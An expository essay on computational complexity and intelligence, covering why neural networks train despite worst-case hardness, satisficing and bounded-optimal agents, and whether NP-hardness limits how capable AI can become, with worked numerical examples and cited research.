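Engineers want a network to perform well on new data, and training error is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for that goal. If some labels are wrong, weights that minimise training error exactly will reproduce the mistakes. Engineers therefore often set aside some of the data and stop training when the error on that part stops falling, even if the training error could go lower.

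Froese and Hertrich note that hardness of training implies hardness of learning when the learner must produce a network of the given size and the data may follow any distribution. The implication can fail if the learner may use a larger network or if the data have a helpful structure, which matters for the argument that training on data cannot produce human-like AI.

Having more units than data points doesn't explain every success. DeepMind trained its 2022 language model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion words and word fragments, about 20 for each of its 70 billion weights. No model could predict such text with zero error, because the same opening words can continue in many ways.

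### What theory says about wide networks

Gradient descent starts from random weights and goes downhill on a nonconvex function, so it could in principle get stuck even when a perfect fit is easy to construct by other means. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) reviews two explanations of why this doesn't happen in very wide networks.

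In the first, the weights are scaled so that each one has to change only slightly for the network to fit the data. The output is then almost a linear function of the changes, so the squared error is almost convex and gradient descent can reach a global minimum. The drawback is that the features the hidden units respond to barely change from their random start, and in practice much of a network's success comes from learning new ones.

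In the second, each of the m units contributes 1/m of the output, and its weights can change a lot. As m grows without limit, theorists can describe the network by how its units are distributed over all possible weights. In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach showed for certain networks that if the starting distribution covers every possibility and training settles, it settles at a global minimum. At any other resting point, units in some region of weights could still lower the error by growing. Some units start out in a position to reach that region and would keep growing, so training would not have settled.

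Petit and colleagues extend this argument to more types of unit and to a single attention layer, the component that language models use to relate words to one another. They assume infinitely many units and a starting distribution that covers everything. They also assume, without proof, that training converges. Their theorem gives no limit on how many units a real network needs or how long training takes, and they write that a general theory for finite networks "remains elusive".

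### Parity

Networks can represent some functions that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. No explanation of fast training can therefore apply to every target function, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*.

The standard example is parity. Given n on-off inputs and a hidden subset S of them, the output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs in S are on, and 0 otherwise. A network with about n ReLU units can compute this for any S. A weighted sum counts the inputs in S that are on, and a zigzag function with about n bends maps the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

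Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that a learner limited to statistical queries cannot learn parities efficiently. Such a learner can query only the average of some quantity over all the examples, and each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the full data fits this description because each slope it follows is an average over the data.

These averages reveal so little because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the outputs are written as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the product of two different parities therefore averages to zero, and the 2ⁿ parities behave like perpendicular directions in space. If we take any quantity g(x) between −1 and 1 and average its product with each parity, the squares of these averages add up to at most 1, by a version of Pythagoras's theorem. So at most 1/τ² parities can have an average larger than τ in size.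 For all the others, 0 is an acceptable answer, so a learner that receives 0 can rule out at most 1/τ² parities.

With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ possible subsets. If τ is 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of them. Each step of gradient descent on a network with a million weights amounts to a million queries, so ruling out all the wrong subsets could take about 10¹⁸ steps. Engineers usually calculate slopes from small random batches of examples. Furman and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues that extends the limit to this kind of training, if the batches are not too small and the slopes have limited precision.

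Other methods find S easily. Each example gives an odd-or-even equation about which inputs belong to S. Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly and needs little more than 100 examples. Gradient descent can also succeed if S is small. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three inputs out of 50, and Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that networks learn parities of a few inputs.

### Hard targets without bad local minima

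Furman and colleagues show that local minima need not be the reason gradient descent fails on parity. They study tree tensor networks, which can represent parity but are simple enough to analyse.

A tree tensor network is a tree in which each node has a small table of numbers. Each node uses its table to combine the lists of numbers from the nodes below it into a new list, which it passes upwards. The new list is proportional to each incoming list when the others stay fixed, just as xy is proportional to x and to y. If the list (1, 0) stands for 0 and (0, 1) stands for 1, a table with eight entries can represent any logical operation on two inputs. A tree of operations that each output 1 when exactly one input is 1 computes parity. Training adjusts the table entries to minimise the average squared error over all possible inputs.

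Furman and colleagues' main theorem is that, for every target the tree can represent exactly, including parity, every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum with zero error. A setting has minimum norm if no other setting computes the same function with a smaller sum of squared entries.

For example, suppose a model multiplies two weights, a and b, and their product is 4. The pair (2, 2) has minimum norm, because its squares add up to 8, while those of (4, 1) add up to 17. If the error depends only on the product, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal remain equal. Furman and colleagues prove a similar result for their trees, so a network that starts with minimum norm keeps it throughout training. They also show that adding the usual penalty for large weights shrinks any imbalance exponentially fast. The theorem needs the minimum-norm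 condition. They construct a local minimum with positive error whose squared entries add up to 14, although the same function can be computed with a sum of 8.

The proof also suggests why training might still be slow. At a minimum-norm point where the slope is zero but the error is not, part of the tree has unused capacity. Each link in that part could carry an extra signal, but the tables at both ends don't use it. Changing only some of the tables has no effect, because a neighbouring table still doesn't use the signal. If all N tables in that part change together by an amount t, the output changes by tᴺ times a pattern that we can choose to lower the error, so the point is a saddle and not a local minimum. But if N = 30 and t = 0.1, the output changes by only about 10⁻³⁰.

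For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the setting in which every table entry is one half, so the network gives even odds for every input. The error can fall only if every table that reads inputs changes, along with the table that produces the output. The researchers prove that moving a short distance r from this setting lowers the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1), where n is the number of inputs. With 64 inputs and r = 0.1, this limit is 10⁻³³ times the constant, which may depend on n.

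Gradient descent can take an enormously long time to leave such a flat saddle. Suppose the error at a distance s from the saddle is sᵏ lower than at the saddle itself, and gradient descent moves at a speed equal to the slope. Getting from s = 0.1 to s = 1 then takes about one unit of time if k = 2, but about 10²⁸ units if k = 33.

This doesn't prove that parity is hard because of flat saddles. Furman and colleagues do not show that gradient descent normally comes near this point, or how quickly the randomness of small batches would push it away. Kearns's theorem is also about the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs, while the example from Furman and colleagues is the parity of all the inputs, a single function that a programmer could build in.

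The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem. AI models wrote the formal proof, and Furman and colleagues confirmed that its statement matches theirs. The formal proof doesn't cover the result about parity.

Ordinary networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions because each input feeds many units, so the links don't form a tree. The theorem can fail if the links form loops, if the tree can't represent the target, or if the error isn't squared. Petit and colleagues note that two-layer ReLU networks can have bad local minima even when some choice of weights fits the target perfectly.

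The theorem does show that the absence of bad local minima is not enough to explain fast training, because parity is hard to learn even without them. An explanation also has to involve the target. Networks may be able to learn practical targets a piece at a time. If we write the inputs as 1 and −1, the parity of three inputs is x₁x₂x₃, and a learner gets almost no signal until it combines all three. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product, but a network can learn x₁ first, then x₁x₂, then the rest. In 2023 Abbe and colleagues linked training time to the largest number of new inputs a network must combine at once. Images and language may well offer such intermediate steps, but nobody has proved that this is why networks learn them.

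## What should an agent do when it cannot compute the best action?

Engineers often stop training a network once its error is low enough, without knowing how much lower it could go. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people decide in much the same way. Economic theory assumed that people know every option, work out where each would lead and pick the best. Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people do these calculations, or even can, when a choice is at all complex.

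### Satisficing

In Simon's alternative, the chooser has an aspiration level that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. She examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level, a procedure Simon later called satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable. She would still rather get $25,000 than $16,000, but she may have to answer each offer before the next one arrives.

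Simon tried the idea on two chess positions. He estimated that there were about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight for each player. Because he searched for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than for the best move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each case.

An agent's aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so an agent that keeps failing to find a good enough option eventually lowers its aspiration level to one it can meet. A more persistent agent keeps its aspiration level and looks for new options instead.

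This adjustment matters because a fixed standard, like the limit in the salesman's yes-or-no question, doesn't make an NP-hard problem easy. A haulier who insists on a tour within 0.001% of the shortest may have to search almost as long as one who wants the shortest. Satisficing saves work only if the standard is loose enough for some fast method to meet.

In 1956 Simon described an environment in which a very simple method is enough. An animal wanders at random along branching paths until it sees food, then goes to it. Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, each step brings 1,000 new points into view, and the animal has 100 steps to find food. The chance that it sees none is 0.9999^100,000, or about one in 22,000. It could find food sooner by planning its route, but that would hardly improve its chances of survival.

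Businesses can also make a problem manageable by simplifying it. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture, gives the example of a factory that has to balance the cost of storing goods against the cost of changing its output. Solving this planning problem exactly under uncertainty can take far too much computation. If the factory treats all the costs as quadratic, the best rule for the simplified problem is a weighted sum that uses only average forecasts of sales, though that rule is at best satisfactory for the real factory.

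### The cost of looking further

Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and inspecting each one costs 0.005. She accepts the first offer above a threshold z. Another offer beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. With an offer of exactly z in hand, she would therefore expect to gain (1 − z)²/2 by looking at one more. At the best threshold this equals the cost:

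(1 − z)²/2 = 0.005, so z = 1 − √(2 × 0.005) = 0.9.

One offer in ten is above 0.9, so she inspects ten on average. The table compares this threshold with others.

| Threshold | Average number of offers | Average price | Price minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.875 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

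Accepting the first offer above 0.9 does at least as well on average as any other strategy. Satisficing can therefore be optimal once we count the cost of searching. In 1961, the economist George Stigler published an influential theory of this kind about buying a used car.

Simon had already worked out a similar case in the appendix to his 1955 paper. A seller with a deadline should accept any offer above what she expects to get by waiting. If offers are again uniform between 0 and 1, but cost nothing to inspect, she expects 0.5 on the last day, when she has to accept whatever comes. The day before, she should accept only offers above 0.5, which gives her 0.625 on average, so the day before that she should accept only offers above 0.625.

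But Simon points out that the seller needs almost complete knowledge of the chances of future offers to calculate these prices. If the offers in our first example never exceeded 0.8, a seller who insisted on 0.9 would pay for inspections forever. The right threshold would be about 0.71. A seller who doesn't know this could start at 0.9 and lower her price by 0.01 after each refusal. By the twelfth offer she would be asking for 0.79, and a sale would be possible.

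Simon thought that real sellers do something like this, starting high and adjusting as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. In his lecture he suggested that this might do as well as an optimal search in the long run, but he didn't prove it, and whether it does depends on how the seller adjusts.

### Deciding how long to think

Thinking is also a search that takes time, which leads to a regress. The seller can calculate the best threshold, but she first has to decide whether the calculation is worth the effort. That decision takes thought too, and she could ask whether that thought is worthwhile, and so on.

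In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good gave the name "type II rationality" to maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. A type II rational chess program would examine whichever positions lead it to the best choice of move within its time limit. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian object that working out which positions to examine can be harder than choosing the move. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for chess, which they describe as far from optimal.

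Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a way of choosing one computation at a time. The value of a computation is

the expected value of the action chosen after it − the expected value of the action preferred now − the cost of the time it takes.

The agent runs the computation with the highest value and acts when no computation has a positive value. A computation that cannot change the agent's choice is never worth running.

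The value of a computation is hard to calculate exactly because some computations are useful only in combination. Suppose a courier has a job that pays £20. She could instead take a job with two parts, each equally likely to pay £12 or nothing, and she can find out about either part for 10p. One enquiry can't change her mind, because good news about one part raises the expected pay only to £18. But if she asks about both, there is a one in four chance that she finds the job pays £24, which is £4 more than her current one. The two enquiries together are therefore worth £1 on average and cost at most 20p, but she won't make the first if she values each one separately.

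Considering every combination avoids this mistake but takes far longer. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes the optimal selection of computations as intractable and instead presents an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of thinking further. The algorithm uses the fact that this value, before any deduction for the computation itself, lies between the value of the next step alone and the value of knowing everything. For the courier, these limits are zero and £1.

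Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), prove several hardness results about choosing what to think about. In one of their examples, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig, and not digging is worth 1.

| Site | Chance of metal | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold) | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| B (silver) | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
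| C (copper) | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

Digging in the wrong place is worth nothing. The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. Without tests, the robot should dig at B, for an expected value of 1.5. With five units of time, it should test B first, then A if there is silver and C if there isn't. This raises the expected value to about 2.28, compared with 2.25 if it starts with C. Testing for gold is worthwhile even after finding silver, because a positive result makes digging at A worth 3⅓ on average.

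The same mathematics applies if the tests are computations. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given option should come first, even if each option needs at most one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. Choosing tests to identify the state of the world can be PSPACE-hard.

Dividing time between problems is hard too, even when we know exactly how much each hour will help. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper that has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. In five hours it can save at most 2.5 units of cost, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4.

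This problem contains the knapsack problem. Suppose work on a city saves nothing for the first c steps, then one unit per step until it has saved v. Choosing which cities to work on is then like choosing parcels of weight c and value v. This result is mild, because fast methods for knapsack come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The problem is easy if each hour on a city helps less than the one before, but Conitzer and Sandholm note that algorithms often need setup time before they improve anything. Local search on a tour can also stall with exchanges of two links and start improving again with exchanges of three.

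A practical way to end the regress is to use a quick rule at some level and not question it further. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), Eric Horvitz and John Breese studied how to divide time between planning and thinking about how to plan. They solved mathematical models of the trade-off and noted that it is sometimes best to spend little or no time thinking about how to plan. According to Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, most current methods decide only how long an agent should think before it starts to act. The few that let it alternate between thinking and acting rely on strong simplifying assumptions.

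### Judging programs instead of actions

An Edge essay describes someone who sees a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the pedestrian away isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge the program that makes the decisions, taking into account how long it takes to decide. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine can run achieves higher average utility in the environments it will face.

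This ends the regress for the agent. A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to work out how long to think or prove that it is optimal. A program that thinks for too long acts too late and scores worse than some other program, so it isn't bounded-optimal.

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three methods of choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The machine must act at a random moment in the next ten seconds, using the best answer it has by then. The slowest method has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so on its own it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second method scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better.

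Running a quick method first can help in more realistic cases. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes and has to finish each letter before the next one arrives. It could use any of 40 neural networks, which took between 1 and 40 units of time to run. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's performance also held up better when the time between letters varied more.

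They also describe a program that works without knowing its deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer. If the deadline is T seconds, the first program in the series with enough time allotted is designed for at least T but less than 2T seconds. Running it and all the earlier ones takes less than 4T seconds in total. A machine four times as fast can finish them all within T seconds, so the series does at least as well on that machine as a program designed for the true deadline does on the original one.

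This works if some signal marks the deadline. If there is no deadline but each extra second has a downside, the program also needs an aspiration level, which sets how good an answer must be before it stops. Someone has to calculate that level, as with the seller's threshold.

Bounded optimality requires the designer to find the best program, which is the hardest computation. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian could find the best sequence for the mail sorter because they considered only sequences of given methods and knew how likely the next letter was to arrive at each moment. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when the choice of programs is wider, so they also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do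 at least as well as any rival on the original machine.

### Resource rationality

Psychologists have used a similar idea to explain human thinking. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out in a 2020 article, researchers assume that the brain can perform certain operations, each of which takes some time or effort. They then work out which heuristic gives the best results after a deduction for the time and effort it uses, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two differ.

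People who estimate a number by adjusting a starting figure tend to stop too close to it, a bias called anchoring. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues' explanation is that if each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, it is best to stop before reaching the most accurate answer.

In 2014 Edward Vul, Griffiths and colleagues argued that it is often best to base a decision on very few imagined outcomes. Suppose one of two options is right, and the first is right with probability p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who could calculate p would choose the likelier option and be right 75% of the time on average. Someone who imagines one outcome, drawn with the correct probabilities, and chooses the option that is right in it will be right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages two-thirds. Imagining three outcomes and following the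 majority raises the average only to 70%. If acting on a choice takes less than 39 times as long as imagining one outcome, imagining a single outcome per choice gives the most correct choices per hour.

Critics object that almost any behaviour is optimal for some list of operations and costs. An explanation therefore means little if the researcher chose the costs to fit the behaviour. It is more convincing if she measures them separately or uses them to predict the results of a new experiment. In a commentary on the 2020 article, Dobromir Rahnev distinguished the method from the claim that people are resource-rational. The method can be useful even where people fall short of the optimum, because it shows by how much.

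Another objection is that finding a good set of heuristics is itself a large search. In *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, van Rooij (2018) considers a "toolbox" of three simple heuristics. Each heuristic checks up to three cues and links each cue to an action, and three more cues determine which heuristic to use. With ten possible cues and 50 actions, there are 10¹² × 50⁹ toolboxes, or about 2 × 10²⁷. Evolution or learning would have to find a good toolbox without trying most of them, but it wouldn't have to find the best one. In this example, a toolbox that is right in half of all situations needs only five of its cues and three of its actions to be correct, which leaves about 10¹⁰ combinations to search.

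### Must a theory of the mind be tractable?

In 2008 Iris van Rooij proposed the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people can have only mental abilities that a brain could compute in a realistic time. A psychologist might, for example, describe perception as finding the most probable explanation of what the senses report. This model defines an output for each input but not the steps the brain takes to reach it. If finding that output is NP-hard, no brain can do it in a realistic time for every large input, assuming P ≠ NP.

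van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing*, points out that psychologists have often used intractability to argue against rival theories when their own had the same problem. NP-hard models are common in theories of vision, language, reasoning and planning.

A common reply is that the brain uses a heuristic. Van Rooij answers that if the heuristic's outputs differ from the model's, the model is wrong about what the brain computes. The psychologist should then describe what the heuristic does.

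Another reply is that the brain only approximates the model. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued that this doesn't by itself make the model tractable, because approximating the most probable explanation can also be NP-hard. The network we built earlier from coin tosses and a 3-SAT formula shows why. Suppose we observe that every clause is true. Then a setting of the variables has a probability above zero only if it satisfies the formula, so finding an explanation even a millionth as probable as the best one would mean finding a solution to the formula.

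Van Rooij lists other kinds of approximation that are also NP-hard, such as finding an explanation whose probability exceeds some fixed level, or finding one that resembles the most probable explanation. Psychologists who say the brain approximates therefore have to specify which kind of approximation they mean and show that it is feasible.

These results concern the worst case, and the brain may rarely meet hard inputs. Van Rooij replies that the model may then be too general, since it could describe people correctly on the inputs they can handle but also cover others that they can't. She suggests looking for the input features that cause the difficulty. As with treewidth, large inputs can be manageable if such a feature stays small. Psychologists can then check whether it is small in everyday life and whether people do worse in experiments when it is large.

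### People on knapsack and salesman problems

In 2016, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts tested people on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. They gave 20 participants eight instances with 10 or 12 items, and each participant tried each instance twice. A computer can solve these instances instantly because they have at most 4,096 possible selections, but only a minority of the participants' attempts reached the optimum.

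Murawski and Bossaerts measured difficulty by how many items someone has to choose correctly before a greedy rule, which loads by value per kilogram, can complete the best load. Participants did worse as this number rose. Suppose the van from our earlier example can carry only 9 kg. The greedy rule picks parcels A and D, worth £75, but B and C are worth £77. If we put B in first, the greedy rule adds C and finds the optimum, so the difficulty is 1. With the original limit of 10 kg, the greedy rule finds the optimum by itself, so the difficulty is 0.

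Participants who found the best selection often did so quickly, but they didn't seem to realise it and kept looking. This is not surprising, because recognising an optimum means showing that no other selection is better. Participants also kept working past the point where further effort was worthwhile, which doesn't fit the theory that people stop searching when the effort outweighs the expected gain.

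In later work with Juan Pablo Franco and others, Murawski and Bossaerts found similar effects in yes-or-no versions of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and 3-SAT. People were less accurate and took longer on instances near the threshold between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable ones. These instances are also hard for backtracking programs.

People do much better when they can see the problem on a map. In experiments on the travelling salesman problem, their tours are typically about 1% longer than the shortest for 10 to 20 cities and about 11% longer for 120, while the nearest-city rule produces tours about 25% longer. In 2006 Matthew Dry and colleagues found that, on maps with 10 to 120 cities, the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of cities.

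People's tours usually weren't optimal on the larger maps, so the finding doesn't mean that people can solve an NP-hard problem in linear time. A flat map also makes the task easier than a table of the same distances would, because people can see at a glance where two links of a tour cross, and uncrossing them always makes the tour shorter.

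## Does intractability limit how capable AI can become?

A computer given the same maps as those participants would find shorter tours, but the problem would still be NP-hard. Some writers infer that AI can never get far ahead of people at hard tasks, because the same wall stops both. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, lays out this argument in order to attack it. In shortened form, its premises are:

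1. Most tasks that require intelligence, such as planning, proving theorems and training neural networks, are NP-hard or worse.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

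If all five are true, even an AI that outperforms everyone will change little. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has similarly argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need not fear for their jobs. More recently, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026) proposed computational hardness as a better guide than "intelligence" to what AI can do.

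### Designing a better designer

The best-known version of the argument is about AI systems that design their own successors. If each system could build a better one, ability might grow explosively. The novelist Ramez Naam argued against this in two guest posts for fellow novelist Charlie Stross. Hertling (2014) replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*.

Naam's example is computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so quickly with the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take about N² steps for a molecule of size N. Suppose, by analogy, that designing a mind of level N takes N² units of work. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it can do twice the team's work in the same time, but that raises the level it can reach by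 a factor of only √2. Naam applies this factor to the team's own level, which he sets at 1, so the AI is at level 2 and its successor is at about 1.41, roughly 70% of its designer's level.

But in this example the team has already built something at level 2. Starting from there, twice the work gives 2 × √2, or about 2.83, which is above the designer's level. Naam's second post assumes that a designer at level 1 can build one at level 2. With N² difficulty, the following generations would reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and none would pass 4, because a designer at level 4 could only build another at level 4. Progress still levels off, as Naam concluded, but at four times the level of the human team.

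This limit depends on two further assumptions: that every AI designs its successor from scratch, and that the amount of hardware stays the same. The table shows the effect of dropping each assumption separately. In the third column, each AI starts from its predecessor's design and does only the additional work. In the last column, each AI starts from scratch but has twice as much hardware as the designer before it.

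| Designer | From nothing, fixed hardware | From the last design, fixed hardware | From nothing, doubling hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 5.7 | 16 |
| Long run | Never passes 4 | Gains about 1.5 each time | Doubles each time |

The difficulty is N² in every column, so the exponent alone doesn't determine the outcome. Naam acknowledged that the calculations in his second post left out general hardware improvements. Gwern also points out that an AI could copy itself, giving it a successor at 100% of its own level for almost no work.

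The exponent does affect whether progress speeds up. In the third column, the level rises by roughly the same amount each time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If reaching level N took N units of work instead of N², every generation would gain the same percentage. With an exponent below 1, each doubling would take less time than the last. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes an analysis that finds such a threshold for AI software, above which better software speeds up research enough to shorten each doubling. Below it, the doublings slow down. Even above the threshold, returns would eventually worsen and the explosion would end.

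Nobody can derive these returns from NP-hardness, because they depend on how much each hour of research improves real systems. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows that progress could explode, settle at a faster pace, or speed up only briefly. It also warns that faster progress could be dangerous if safety research and public understanding failed to keep up. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that even fully automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. Hertling compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

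### Testing the premises

Under the first premise, a task means finding an exact optimum in the worst case. Average cases can be much easier, and an approximate answer is often enough. Gwern adds that an agent can specialise. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs about n log n steps, but a program that sorts only short numbers can put them into bins one digit at a time, which takes time proportional to n.

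An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at recognising its surroundings, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor for it to scan. Someone who wants to read an encrypted message may be unable to factor the key, but there can be other ways to get the message. Gwern notes that, according to the documents Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency avoids having to break encryption by planting hardware, tapping cables and obtaining keys through legal orders.

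The record tours and the SAT solvers show that the second premise is false for many instances people want solved. Gwern cites a planning program from 2012 that solved one problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, excluding the time to translate it into SAT.

Gwern disputes the third premise, arguing that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two agents can use algorithms with the same growth rate, but one may run its algorithm a thousand times faster or have a million times as many processors. How much this advantage helps depends on the growth rate. With a 2ⁿ algorithm, a million times as much computing power lets an agent handle only about 20 more items, so Gwern's objection fails for problems where no method is better than exponential search.

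The argument that intractability limits AI fails when agents use heuristics, as they usually do. Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers, so it implies nothing about the difference between them. He writes that robots wouldn't have to solve every problem in NP quickly to defeat humanity. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Myhrvold's examples of impressive AI were chess and Go. Both are at least PSPACE-hard on boards of arbitrary size, yet programs play them far better than any person.

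Chess also shows how a modest advantage can grow. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can also have large effects in business. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a great deal from cutting its costs by 1%.

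Gwern's other reply to the fourth premise comes from biology. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. The cat doesn't seem eleven times as clever as the mouse, so more neurons may well bring diminishing returns. People have nevertheless remade much of the planet and driven many other species extinct.

These examples show that NP-hardness doesn't imply that a more capable AI would have only a small advantage, but they don't prove that its advantage would be large. The best known world tour is already within 0.05% of the shortest, so no planner could shorten it by more than that. The possible gain is small because existing heuristics already do so well on this problem, even though it is NP-hard. An AI has more room to improve on present methods where they fall far short of the optimum, provided that better solutions are feasible to compute.

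The payoffs in the fourth and fifth premises are also an empirical matter. According to the blog Noahpinion, superhuman AI has already arrived but the world has changed little so far. If so, high capability may produce small effects for a while, though slow adoption would explain this just as well as computational hardness would.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern, and too far, in claiming that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI. To break an ordinary RSA key, an AI would still need a new algorithm, a large quantum computer or a way to steal the key. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes the present as "Optiland", where AI and other advances bring most of the benefits people expected from P = NP while codes remain unbroken.

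### The Ingenia theorem

Naam's argument is about how far AI could surpass people. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that even building an AI with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and they offer a formal proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect data about what people do and use any learning method, present or future.

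In their problem, AI-by-Learning, a situation s is a string of n binary digits and a behaviour is a string of m digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The data are pairs of situations and behaviours drawn from a distribution D. Given a size limit K, Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

the probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

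The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The learning method needs to produce such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose people might respond to a situation in 10 of 1,000 possible ways. A random guess would be right 1% of the time, and a program that is right 1.1% of the time may be good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues also guarantee that a suitable program exists.

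Their proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a supply of examples (x, y), where x has n binary digits and y is 0 or 1, together with a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true. In the first case, some fast program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x. In the second, no program of that size, fast or slow, is right with probability above

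1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n this is barely better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which case holds, and van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this is intractable.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, with K = k. We would run it many times and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find a program that clearly beats chance. Otherwise, no program clearly beats chance.

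For instance, if each run of the method has a 1% chance of producing a program that is right 51% of the time, 459 runs give a 99% chance of producing at least one such program. Testing each program on about 200,000 fresh examples is enough to tell 51% accuracy from 50%. This procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance and, through it, every problem in NP. The conclusion therefore assumes that no fast randomised algorithm can solve every problem in NP, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

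Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however human it seems. They predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing such systems as decoys. They say the same of systems built only for language, reasoning or perception. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

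### Does the theorem cover human behaviour?

The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not be related to human behaviour, so the reduction works only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that a method could fail at this and still learn human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess, which excludes many distributions in advance.

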